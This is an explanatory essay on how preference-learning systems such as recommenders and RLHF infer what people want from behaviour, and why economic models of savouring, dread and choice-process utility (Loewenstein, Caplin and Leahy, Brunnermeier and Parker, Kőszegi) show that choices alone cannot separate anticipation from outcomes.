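# Learning human preferences when people value anticipation more than outcomes

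## Why behaviour can mislead a system that learns preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want, so that software can act on it. Recommender systems use it to pick posts, films and hotels, and AI developers use it to fit chatbots to human judgements. Nearly all of it starts from behaviour, such as what someone clicked, how long they watched or which of two answers they picked, because behaviour is easy to record. Inferring wants from behaviour is fairly safe when people act only for what they end up with, but less so when some of the value comes earlier, from looking forward to a thing or choosing it.

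A person might browse holiday listings every evening, save dozens of them, and almost never book. A recommender that learns from clicks will score holiday listings highly for this person and show more of them. That may be exactly what the person wants. Or they may want one real trip and never get round to it, or wish they had gone to bed an hour ago. The click log could look the same in all three cases.

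### From clicks to an estimate of what someone wants

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified account of the similar steps that most commercial recommenders follow. The system first narrows a pool of items, sometimes billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, such as clicking, sharing or lingering. It then combines those probabilities into a score, typically a weighted sum that includes other signals, and sorts the candidates by score. Many systems then reorder the list for variety.

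Suppose the system scores a click by the holiday browser as 1, a save as 5 and a booking as 50. A villa in the Maldives has a 60% chance of a click, a 20% chance of a save and a 0.1% chance of a booking, so its expected score is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.65. A cottage two hours away has chances of 20%, 5% and 1%, so its expected score is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.95. The system ranks the villa first, although the user is ten times as likely to book the cottage.

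Clicks, viewing time, swipes and return visits are forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a service. Engagement optimisation is the practice of ranking items to raise those measures, and it is in current use. The feed code that the social network X published in January 2026 ranks everything by predicted probabilities of engagement, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, so the correlation may not exist.

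None of the predictions requires a view about what the person wants, because a forecast that someone will click is right or wrong whatever the click means to them. The designer adopts such a view when setting the weights, by treating a likely click as a reason to show the item. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) defends a version of this assumption for hotel search, arguing that a judgement made before the stay reflects preference because the user would probably make the same choice again in similar circumstances. The person who browses holidays every night meets that condition, but it still isn't clear what they prefer.

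Designers know that a click is weak evidence of what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts in anger, click to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation, and that an explicit "like" is better evidence of value than a click. The usual remedy is to rank signals by strength. *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a paper on automated travel planning, instructs a language model to role-play users of a Chinese travel platform and generate browsing histories. In its instructions, a click means curiosity, a save means that the place appeals, and a booking means commitment. Simulated users may save only places that match their profile. This ranking doesn't account for someone who saves dozens of places because saving them is pleasant, and it would treat those saves as strong evidence of preference, second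 only to a booking.

Airbnb's search ranking, as Tan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning*, describe it, takes more care over where the ladder leads. Guests there can spend several weeks and dozens of searches before they request a stay. People who do not book outnumber those who do by about ten to one, and actions such as clicks outnumber bookings by about a hundred to one, so a model that learned only from bookings would throw away most of the data. The engineers therefore break the probability of a successful booking into a chain:

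P(uncancelled booking) = P(click) × P(long look | click) × P(payment page | long look) × P(request | payment page) × P(host accepts | request) × P(no cancellation | host accepts)

Training credits each milestone according to how often it leads to a booking that nobody cancels. More clicks without more bookings would count as a failure, because guests would have put more effort into each booking. This avoids the mistake of showing people villas just to get clicks, but it assumes that an evening of browsing is effort people put up with to find a stay, which is also wrong for someone who enjoys the evening.

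Reward inference approaches the problem more formally. It means estimating the goals that would explain a person's observed behaviour. Its best-known form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have a close relative in dynamic discrete choice; Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two together. The researcher describes the person's situation as a set of states *s*, the actions *a* open in each, and the chances of moving from one state to another. The researcher then assumes that the person acts to make the expected value of

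r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible, where *r* is the reward for an action in a state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The task is to find the *r* under which such a person would have behaved most like the real one.

Real people are inconsistent, so the methods allow for noise. The commonest way of doing so, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain and criticise, is the Boltzmann model:

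P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility, and β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. The person picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best option when β is large. Suppose that on 100 evenings the holiday browser goes on browsing 98 times and books twice. With β = 1, the model puts the utility of browsing above that of booking by ln(98/2), or about 3.9. That figure correctly summarises the behaviour under the model, but it doesn't show why the person browses.

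Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, relies on the same assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard version, in which one fixed β represents all the noise in those choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice directly to revealed preference theory.

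The assumption is useful because an estimate of what someone wants helps a system make predictions about situations nobody has yet observed. A system can copy behaviour without the assumption, as in imitation learning, which Rawat and Rust contrast with reward inference. Google Maps researchers used reward inference to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Few drivers, presumably, choose a route for the pleasure of choosing, so relying on revealed preference does little harm there. It can do much more harm in other settings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that the inferred reward can be very fragile when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. More data may not help, because many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust stress. This is an identification problem, in which even unlimited data of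 the available kind could not distinguish between some explanations.

Once deployed, a system also influences the behaviour it learns from. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which behaviour produces data, the data feeds the algorithm, the algorithm shapes what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. If someone browsing clicks on villas, the system shows them villas, and next month's log contains more clicks on villas. Some of the apparent preference for villas then comes from what the system showed.

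### Five kinds of utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". **Decision utility** is the weight an option carries in choice, inferred from behaviour. For the holiday browser, opening another listing has higher decision utility than pressing "book". **Experienced utility** is how good or bad an episode feels while the person lives it. The episode could be the hour on the sofa with the listings, or the week by the sea if they book it.

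They illustrate the gap with a profoundly amnesic patient who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. The patient forgets the shock by the next morning, and so is equally likely to use either toaster. The toasters have equal decision utility but very unequal experienced utility. An observer who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

The other three terms concern where value comes from. **Outcome utility** is the value a person gets from the outcome itself, here the week away, apart from expecting it or choosing it. **Anticipatory utility** is the value a person gets now from expecting a future outcome, whether or not it arrives. Its positive form is savouring and its negative form is dread, so a person browsing trips might savour the beach and dread the flight. Economists have built formal models of both. The line between expecting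 and daydreaming is a little unclear in this example, since a person who almost never books may expect a trip only in the loosest sense ("some year").

**Choice-process utility** is the positive or negative value a person gets from the act of choosing, apart from what they choose. The person browsing may enjoy comparing terraces and hunting for bargains, or may find it tiring and worry about picking the wrong island. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024) that the revealed-preference approach to welfare faces a fundamental difficulty when choosing itself affects people, for example through guilt, pride or anxiety.

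These terms overlap on purpose. Savouring a trip is pleasant, so it also belongs to experienced utility, and it can lead the person to return to the app, which gives it decision utility. Kahneman and colleagues give a Kenya safari, together with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards, as an example of an outcome that extends over time. One could add the months of looking forward to the safari, which for some people might be the larger part.

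### Four explanations of the same evening

The person browsing may enjoy the evenings for the anticipation. They look at the pictures and imagine being there, and their pleasure doesn't depend on going. A system that had learned this would keep showing them listings they enjoy daydreaming about and stop pushing them to book. It would count an enjoyable evening without a booking as a success, although a sales funnel would record it as a lost customer.

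Someone who browses holidays may instead enjoy choosing, which is easy to confuse with anticipation. Suppose a friend books the perfect holiday for them. This gives someone who savours trips a definite one to look forward to, but it deprives someone who enjoys choosing of the activity they like. That person might have been just as happy planning the friend's holiday. For someone like this, the system should offer variety and good tools for comparison. It should not shorten the search or finish it for them, even if it could find and book the best trip in ten seconds, because they enjoy the search itself.

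The third explanation is a forecast error, a wrong prediction of how much one will enjoy an outcome. The person browses because they expect to love the trip, and only money or leave holds them back, but they would be bored by the second day. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, name two sources of such errors: people underestimate how far they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. Enjoyment of a trip is hard to predict because, as Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*, a destination is more than its measurable features and travellers have to judge a whole experience in advance. In this case the system should not treat the person's enthusiasm as a measure of how much they would enjoy the holiday. It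 should help them predict better before they pay, by showing them accounts from similar travellers or reminding them how they rated earlier trips.

Finally, the person may feel drawn to browse and then regret it. They open the app without quite deciding to and close it annoyed. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the pull an option exerts on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure it gives when obtained. Either can occur without the other. People can also regret things they like. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the "guilty pleasure", a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. They model such a guest as an impulsive system and a reflective one sharing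 control. For this person, the system should show fewer listings, build in places to stop, and respect any limit the person sets.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Using these instead of revealed preferences would address the forecast error and the regretted pull, at least in principle. It would not resolve the other two, because a well-informed person with excellent self-control might still spend the evening looking at villas.

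Cases that combine savouring with a mistaken forecast are harder. Someone can enjoy looking forward to a trip that they would not enjoy taking. Correcting the forecast would spoil that pleasure, but leaving it uncorrected might one day lead them to spend two thousand pounds on the trip.

### Which satisfactions to serve, and how to find out

A designer has to decide which of these satisfactions a system should serve when they conflict, and work out what data would let the system tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a platform that aims only at its users' happiness will go wrong if it infers what they want directly from their behaviour. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) finds that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so a designer would not find the answers there.

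Economic theory can show how savouring and dread would alter choices, and which patterns of choice would fit more than one explanation. Experiments can test whether people value anticipation for itself. In a particularly clean test, researchers offer people non-instrumental information, which is news about an outcome that they cannot use to change it, such as the snow report for a ski trip that is already paid for and can no longer be cancelled. Other experiments measure wanting, waiting and enjoying separately, or vary the act of choosing while holding the outcome fixed. Platforms' records show what happens when engagement rises or falls, and trials of alternative learning methods show whether a system can recover more about preferences than it could from behaviour alone. Whether savouring a trip that never happens makes a life go better is a philosophical question that measurement will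 not settle.

Hindsight feedback, a rating given after the person has seen how things turned out, can expose a forecast error that clicks would not. According to *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems*, such feedback is often hard to collect, and remarks about "expectation gaps" in reviews are not necessarily evidence of preference. Those remarks are still among the most useful things a review can contain for finding forecast errors. The holiday browser presents a more basic problem, because someone who almost never travels has almost no trips to rate. They could only rate the evening they spent browsing, and travel sites seldom ask about that.

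## Economic models of pleasure and dread before an outcome

The idea that looking forward to something is itself a pleasure dates back at least to 1789, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham included the pleasures of expectation among fourteen kinds of simple pleasure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. These pleasures come from contemplating a future pleasure while believing that it will happen. He listed the pleasures of imagination separately because they can also concern the future but don't require belief. His list of pains included apprehension, which is the painful counterpart of expectation, and disappointment, which follows when a confident expectation suddenly ends.

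The economist William Stanley Jevons tried to put this into mathematical form. In an 1866 summary of his theory, he wrote that an expected pleasure or pain produces a similar feeling now, weakened by its uncertainty and its distance in time. He then saw this only as a complication to the rest of the theory, but gave it a larger role in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), where he suggested that thoughtful people's strongest motives come from anticipating a long future. He argued that the strength of an anticipated feeling depends on the strength of the future feeling and the time left, and increases faster as the event approaches. An event a year away affects us about equally from one day to the next, while an important event three days away affects us more each day.

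Jevons also compared the will to a pendulum. Just as physicists measure gravity by its effect on a pendulum, he thought economists could measure feelings by their effect on decisions, which market prices record. This is close to the assumption of revealed preference, and it has the same problem when people act partly for the pleasure of looking forward.

Later economists mostly left anticipation out of their models. Their standard model of choice over time, discounted utility, gives a future pleasure less weight the further away it is. It predicts that people will want good things as soon as possible and bad things as late as possible. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that someone who applied this rule to everything would always take the best outcome first and the worst last, and would prefer a falling standard of living to a rising one.

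### A survey about a kiss

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid each of five outcomes: gaining $4, losing $4, losing $1,000, receiving a non-lethal electric shock, and getting a kiss from a film star of their choice. The students assumed that each outcome was certain to happen, and priced it both immediately and after delays ranging from three hours to ten years.

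The money amounts lost value with delay, as the standard model predicts, but the kiss gained value when the delay was short. On average, the students would pay 1.30 times as much for a kiss in three hours as for an immediate one, 1.59 times as much for a kiss in a day, and 1.78 times as much for one in three days. The ratio was 1.31 at a year and 0.64 at ten years. They would pay about the same to avoid a shock in three days as to avoid an immediate one, but roughly 1.8 times as much to avoid one in ten years.

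These answers were hypothetical. The standard error on the three-day figure for the kiss was 0.49, so the survey can't show whether the kiss was worth more at three days than at one. The dread result has some behavioural support, since Loewenstein cites earlier experiments with real shocks that gave similar results. He also asked 37 people how much they would need to be paid immediately to clean a hundred hamster cages. On average, they asked for $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year, and only two asked for less for the later date. That question was also hypothetical, but it is closer to an ordinary economic decision.

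Loewenstein chose the kiss to rule out two other reasons for waiting. People sometimes delay a pleasure to prepare for it, as when they skip lunch before a big dinner, or because it will be scarcer later. A film star's kiss is as scarce today as in three days, and preparing for it seems unlikely to take three days. Some students may have wanted time to get over their nerves, which would explain why they preferred tomorrow to now, but not why they preferred three days to tomorrow.

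### Building anticipation into the value of waiting

Loewenstein's model describes someone who knows at time 0 that they will start to enjoy something at time *T*. The enjoyment lasts for a duration *L* and gives a constant flow of utility *U* while it lasts. At any earlier moment *t*, the person also gets anticipatory utility:

A(t) = α ∫ e^(−δ(s−t)) U ds, for s from T to T+L

 = (α/δ) · U · e^(−δ(T−t)) · (1 − e^(−δL))

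The integral adds up every moment of the coming pleasure, giving less weight to more distant ones. The parameter α measures vividness, or how easily the person can imagine the outcome. The parameter δ measures how fast anticipation fades with distance in time, so someone with a low δ savours or dreads things that are a long way off. As Jevons thought it should, A(t) is larger for longer and better pleasures and rises increasingly fast as the event approaches.

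The next step is to add up all the anticipation between now and *T*, add the enjoyment itself, and discount both at the ordinary rate *r*:

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) A(t) dt + ∫ e^(−rt) U dt, the second integral running from T to T+L

Solving the integrals gives

V(T) = U · [ a · (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) + b · e^(−rT) ]

where a = α(1 − e^(−δL)) / (δ(δ − r)) and b = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r. The term with *a* is the value of savouring, and the term with *b* is the value of the thing itself. Loewenstein assumes that δ is greater than *r*, because people take account of distant events, for instance by saving for retirement, even when they don't yet savour or dread them.

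The person will prefer some delay to none if V rises as *T* increases from zero. Differentiating V and setting *T* = 0 gives the condition

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the savouring gained from a very short delay, and the right side is the value lost by postponing the enjoyment. For a very brief pleasure the condition is approximately α > r, so vividness only has to exceed the discount rate. For a very long pleasure it is approximately α > δ, which is harder to meet. People should therefore be most willing to wait for things that are brief and easy to imagine, such as a kiss.

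When an outcome is unpleasant, both the outcome and its anticipation have negative value. Someone facing a brief, vivid pain may therefore prefer to get it over with, although they would put it off if they could delay it long enough. Loewenstein gives the example of a person who avoids the dentist until a reminder card arrives, then asks for the first available appointment. The card limits how long they can postpone the visit, and within that limit waiting only adds dread.

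### What a learner would infer from a postponed dinner

Suppose the pleasure is a dinner lasting about two and a half hours, or a tenth of a day, so L = 0.1. Let δ = 0.5, r = 0.05 and α = 0.2 per day. The left side of the condition is 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about 0.0195, and the right side is 1 − e^(−0.005), or about 0.0050. The left side is larger, so this person would rather wait.

To find the best delay, set the derivative of V to zero. With a ≈ 0.0434 and b ≈ 0.0998, this gives

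T = ln( δa / (r(a + b)) ) / (δ − r) = ln(3.03) / 0.45 ≈ 2.46 days

By then, discounting has reduced the dinner's value by 11.6%, but savouring has added 25.7% of the value of an immediate dinner. The total is about 14.2% higher than the value of eating now.

Suppose a learner fits a discount rate to this person's valuations of dinners at different delays, without allowing for anticipation. The person's true rate is 5% a day throughout.

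| Delay | Value without anticipation (now = 1) | Value with anticipation (now = 1) | Daily discount rate inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.951 | 1.101 | −9.6% |
| 2.46 days | 0.884 | 1.142 | −5.4% |
| 7 days | 0.705 | 0.998 | about 0% |
| 30 days | 0.223 | 0.320 | +3.8% |

At the preferred delay, the learner would infer that the person values future pleasures more than present ones, by about 5% a day. This corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 1.055 in the reward inference formula, whereas the true value is 0.951. Reward inference normally requires γ to be below 1, so the learner would have to explain the delay some other way, perhaps by inferring that the restaurant is better on Thursdays.

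The inferred rate also changes with the delay, although nothing about the person has changed. Loewenstein warned economists that discount rates estimated from short delays would be more biased than those from long ones, and that a rate estimated from one kind of good shouldn't be used for another. With the numbers above, the person would want any pleasure lasting more than about ten days to start immediately. A system that had learned from their dinners that they like to wait would wrongly predict that they want to delay a two-week holiday.

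Anticipation also makes the value of one event depend on what follows it. Loewenstein asked 37 undergraduates when they would like a dinner at a fancy French restaurant, and 84% chose next weekend over this weekend. When he added a lobster dinner two weekends away to both options, 57% chose to have the French dinner this weekend. If people valued each dinner separately, as is usually assumed, the addition should have made no difference. Loewenstein's explanation is that next weekend people will already have the lobster dinner to look forward to, so they have less need of the French dinner then and would rather use it to brighten this weekend. A recommender that scored each dinner separately would not capture this effect.

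### When the day arrives

On the chosen evening, eating now is worth 1 to the person in the example, and eating in another two and a half days is worth 1.14. They have the same reason to wait as before, so they could keep postponing the dinner indefinitely. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because economists usually worry about people who consume *sooner* than they planned. He mentions children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale, and adults who say they desperately need a holiday but keep saving up their days off. These adults would look much like the holiday browser who never books.

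Loewenstein thought people would usually stop short of endless postponement, because someone who keeps putting off the dinner will stop believing in it and can no longer savour it. Reservations and plans with friends also help prevent endless postponement. If he is right, it should be rarer than the equations suggest, at least among people who need to believe in a plan to enjoy it. Daydreamers, whose pleasure Bentham would have classed under imagination, might keep postponing much longer.

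Loewenstein's model covers only outcomes that are certain, so it also leaves out the boost to savouring that later researchers think comes from surprising good news. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, brought uncertainty into the theory. Standard expected utility theory values a gamble as the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Caplin and Leahy extended it to include feelings people have before they know the outcome, such as hope and anxiety, and showed that these feelings can make plans inconsistent over time.

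A simplified version with two dates shows why. Let F be the gamble the person faces, a(F) the feeling it gives them beforehand, and u(z) the utility of the outcome *z*. The person's valuations are

Beforehand: a(F) + E[u(z)]

On the day: E[u(z)]

Suppose someone is considering a June trek in the mountains. From January onwards, they would get 30 units of pleasure from looking forward to it. The trek itself would be cold and expensive, and worth 10 units less than staying at home. In January, planning to go is worth 30 − 10 = 20 units, so they plan to go. By June they have already had the 30 units, and cancelling won't take them away. Going is now worth −10, so they cancel, even though they have learned nothing new about trekking and haven't given in to an impulse.

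But if the person knows in January that they will cancel in June, they can't really look forward to going, and they lose the 30 units. They might do better to buy a non-refundable ticket. Kőszegi later built a general model of anticipation that requires people to expect only what they will actually do. Similarly, someone might choose a safe investment to avoid months of dread, then want to switch to a riskier one just before the results are due, when little time is left to worry.

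In *Anticipatory Utility*, a short retrospective, Caplin recalls that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model forces like fear, because they affect choices only indirectly. He replied that the same argument would rule out modelling utility and beliefs. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain how an observer would measure fear.

In *Living with Risk*, Epstein (2008) tried to find a sign of anticipatory feelings in people's choices. If you choose between a certain prize and a lottery ticket two periods before the draw, you might pick the ticket because you will have a long time to enjoy the thought of winning. One period later, with the draw close, you might prefer the certain prize. If you can foresee this change, you will want to commit to the ticket now and will turn down an offer to decide later, even though that offer includes the ticket. In the standard model, by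 contrast, an extra option can never make a person worse off.

Epstein doesn't consider either choice a mistake. He compares the person to someone who prefers coffee to orange juice as long as there is sugar, and knows that the sugar will soon run out. The time left for savouring is like the sugar. A learner that saw the person pick the ticket on Monday and the cash on Friday might treat the difference as noise, and so lose the information in both choices. A wish to commit would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because, as Epstein acknowledges, people want to commit for many reasons. One is to avoid temptation, as with the party guest who wants the crisps moved out of reach.

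Many people go on the holidays they have looked forward to, so anticipation does not always make people abandon their plans. *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves* (Cosaert and Potoms, 2024) offers an explanation by modelling a consumer as a negotiation between three selves, who enjoy looking forward to an event, remembering it and the event itself. As the event gets closer, there is less time left to look forward to it, which would normally give the consumer a reason to change the plan. The plan stays consistent if the anticipating self gains just enough influence over decisions to make up for this. This condition is strong, although the paper cites some evidence that people care more about having things improve over short periods than over long ones.

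Cosaert and Potoms tested a version with only the anticipating and experiencing selves on a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households, and it could account for the behaviour of about two-thirds of the households. Among these, restaurants, cinema, recreation and long-distance travel showed relatively strong signs of anticipation. They call this strong evidence of savouring, which seems too generous, because the test detects spending that is tilted towards the end of the period, and they note that unpleasant comparisons with past consumption would push spending the same way. The data are consistent with savouring, and they at least show that a model with anticipation doesn't have to predict constant changes of plan.

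### Choosing beliefs for the pleasure they give

In the models so far, people are right about what they are looking forward to. Loewenstein's diner knows when the dinner will be and how good, and Epstein's ticket-holder knows the odds. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, drop this assumption. If people enjoy expecting good things, they can enjoy themselves more by expecting too much. The cost is that they will make worse decisions, because they act on the same beliefs that they enjoy. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that people end up with the beliefs that strike the best balance, which are those that maximise

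W = E[ (1/T) · Σ Êₜ(U) ], summing over periods t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of periods and Êₜ(U) is how happy the person is in period *t*, which depends on what they expect under their own beliefs. The outer E averages over outcomes using the true probabilities. In the model, people become optimistic automatically and don't know that their beliefs are biased.

Brunnermeier and Parker's main result is that a little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. In an invented example, someone overestimates the chance of a good outcome by ε, gains ε from the extra anticipation, and loses 5ε² from the resulting bad decisions. An error of 0.02 brings a gain of 0.02 and a loss of only 0.002. The best error is 0.1, which brings a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.05. At 0.2 the gain and the loss are equal. The loss starts out small because a person with accurate beliefs is already making the best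 decision, and small departures from the best decision do little harm.

Their model helps explain why people buy lottery tickets while avoiding other risks. A ticket loses money on average, but it costs little and lets the holder dream about winning. People in the model can misjudge the odds of something possible but can't believe in something impossible, so they need a ticket to have that dream. Optimism can also lead people to bet against each other. In one example, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well, but no investor believes this in equilibrium. Instead, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it.

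Accurate beliefs would be best if well-being depended only on the enjoyment of each period's consumption, and not on anticipation or memory. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that economists who assume accurate beliefs are inconsistent, because they describe people who care about the future when they plan but get no pleasure or pain from thinking about it.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, someone who savours the thought of a holiday they would not enjoy taking overestimates it because they enjoy anticipation. If their beliefs were already optimal, correcting the error would lower their well-being as the model measures it. The model also implies that optimism should be greatest where mistakes do the least harm. Someone who browses holidays but never books one could therefore greatly overestimate how much they would enjoy the Maldives.

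This does not mean that systems should leave pleasant errors uncorrected. Brunnermeier and Parker describe their account of how the mind reaches these beliefs as speculative, and people's optimism about their own chances might have other causes, such as remembering successes better than failures. Their measure of well-being also leaves out Bentham's pain of disappointment. In the model, an investor who expected to win and loses is no less happy afterwards than one who expected to lose. If disappointment hurts, the best amount of optimism is smaller than the model implies, and someone who takes disappointment badly could be better off expecting too little.

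## Why choices alone cannot separate anticipation from outcomes

Models of savouring and dread include anticipation in a person's utility. A system that learns from choices has to separate it from the utility of outcomes, and Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, worked out how far this is possible. He proved that anticipation can make behaviour differ from the standard model in only three ways. A person can care a great deal about anticipation and still show none of these differences.

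### Expecting only what you will do

Kőszegi's model has two periods. In period 1 a person gets an outcome z₁ and forms an expectation f₁, a probability distribution over what might happen next. In period 2 they choose from the available options and get an outcome z₂. His example is a basketball player recovering from knee surgery. The state of her knee is an outcome, and her pleasure at the thought of playing again comes from f₁. Her utility in each period can depend on z₁, f₁ and z₂ together, so an expectation can please her by itself and can also make a poor recovery more disappointing.

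By period 2 the player can no longer change what she expected, so she does whatever is best given that expectation. But she can also predict her own behaviour, so in period 1 she can't expect to do something that she won't do. Kőszegi calls a pattern of choices and expectations a personal equilibrium if it meets two requirements:

- each choice is the best one available when she makes it, taking as given any expectation she has already formed;
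- f₁ matches the outcomes that her choice in period 2 will actually produce.

The second requirement rules out the pleasant self-deception in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Kőszegi admits that this assumption is strong, but the person only has to predict her own behavior, whereas players in ordinary game theory have to predict one another's.

### Three signs of anticipation

His main result, Theorem 3, concerns a person who meets four conditions:

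- Non-satiation: whatever she expected, there is no upper limit to how good the outcome in period 2 could be for her.
- Information neutrality: she doesn't mind whether news that she can't act on comes now or later.
- Time consistency: if in period 2 she would rather depart from what she expected to do, then in period 1 she would also have preferred to expect the departure and carry it out.
- Stability: if she could settle into either of two expectations and fulfil it, she is indifferent between the two choices whichever expectation she holds.

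In every decision problem, such a person behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of a function v(z₁, z₂) that depends only on outcomes. An observer could not distinguish her from someone with no anticipatory feelings by her choices. In the proof, v is the utility she gets from each outcome when she knows in advance that it is coming, so it combines her pleasure in looking forward to the outcome with her pleasure in the outcome itself.

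Non-satiation holds in nearly all applications, so if anticipation makes a visible difference, the person must break one of the other three conditions. For example, someone breaks information neutrality if she knows she will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000 and wants to find out which, although she can do nothing with the news. She may dislike disappointments more than she likes pleasant surprises, and finding out now spares her both. Partial news can be worse than none. Kőszegi describes a job seeker who is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or an awful one. With his numbers, learning the result early is worth 3 units to her, but learning only whether she got the mediocre job leaves her 1 unit worse off on average, because she may then know that she got either the best job or the worst, but not which.

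Time inconsistency led the person planning a June trek to cancel it. Kőszegi shows that this inconsistency can arise even if the person weighs expectations and outcomes the same way in both periods, and that options a person never takes can still affect what they do. The basketball player might train hard on her own only because knowing she could hire a trainer if she had to keeps her optimistic. A learner that recorded only her actions would miss the trainer's effect on them.

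Choices are not stable when expectations are self-fulfilling. A shopper who expects to buy a pair of shoes would feel a loss if she went without them, so she buys them. If she had expected not to buy them, she would feel paying for them as a loss and keep her money. At some prices, either expectation would come true, so the same person could buy the shoes one day and not the next without any change in her tastes.

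A person who postpones a dinner to savour it looks the same as a person who likes Thursday dinners, because the function v can give any value to "nothing today and dinner on Thursday". A simple wish to wait is therefore not one of the three signs. The theorem still helps a learner by narrowing the search to three kinds of behaviour, though each can also have other causes, such as temptation.

### Two people who always choose alike

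Kőszegi gives a pair of utility functions that no choices by the person could separate. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of something good, such as money. Ruth cares only about what arrives, and Hugo cares only about what he expects to arrive:

Ruth: u₁ = z₂

Hugo: u₁ = E[f₁]

In period 2 both of them simply take the larger amount. In period 1, Ruth wants the highest average outcome. Hugo wants the highest average expectation, but his expectations are correct, so over all the news he might receive they average out to the same number:

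E[ E(z₂ | what Hugo knows in period 1) ] = E[z₂]

This is the law of iterated expectations, and it means Ruth and Hugo rank every option the same way. Given a choice between £4 for certain and a lottery ticket with an even chance of £10, both take the ticket, which is worth £5 to each. Neither cares about hearing the result early, because Hugo would then expect £10 half the time and nothing the other half, which still averages £5. Anyone who cares partly about hope and partly about outcomes, in any proportion, would make the same choices.

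The identification problem arises here even without noise or mistakes. Kőszegi mentions in a footnote that models that predict the same behaviour can have very different implications for welfare, and then sets welfare aside.

The tie is exact only if pleasure rises in proportion to the amount expected. If Hugo's pleasure followed the square root of the probability, a 50% chance of winning would give him 71% of the pleasure of certainty, and he would pay to avoid hearing the result early. Few people are likely to feel pleasure in exact proportion to the probability. But if their pleasure is nearly proportional, the deviation would have only a small effect on their choices, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

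Kőszegi also suggests a way to tell Ruth from Hugo, at least in principle. Suppose each has a representative who knows their preferences and chooses for them. An experimenter can offer the representative options that a rational person could never be offered directly, because what is expected differs from what happens. One option might be a month of expecting £10 followed by nothing, and the other a month of expecting nothing followed by £10. Hugo's representative would choose the first option and Ruth's would choose the second.

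This is circular as a way of measuring preferences, because the representative must already know what the observer wants to find out. But it does show that Ruth and Hugo really do differ, and that someone better informed than they are could act on the difference. If Ruth and Hugo themselves held mistaken beliefs, that wouldn't help the observer tell them apart, because a person who overestimates the odds still chooses as though the outcome will match the expectation.

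### A match who will not reply

Online services often have information that their users lack. Suppose Ruth and Hugo use the same dating service, write to one person at a time, and wait a week for a reply. Ruth gets a utility of 1 from a reply. Hugo's utility is the probability he assigns, while waiting, to getting one. Each has written to someone who they think has a 30% chance of replying, but the service's records show that this person has stopped using the site and will never reply.

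| Situation | Ruth, who cares about replies | Hugo, who cares about hope |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a match with a 30% chance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Writes to a match with a 20% chance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Writes to the 30% match and learns the answer at once | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The service knows there will be no reply and keeps quiet | 0 | 0.30 |
| The service knows there will be no reply and says so | 0 | 0 |

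The first three rows show how Ruth and Hugo see their options, and these rows are the same for both. They would also pay the same for a feature that improved their chances. The last two rows show what the service can see. Ruth loses nothing by being told, while Hugo loses a week of hope. Hugo just knows less than the service does; he isn't misjudging how much he would enjoy a reply or acting on impulse.

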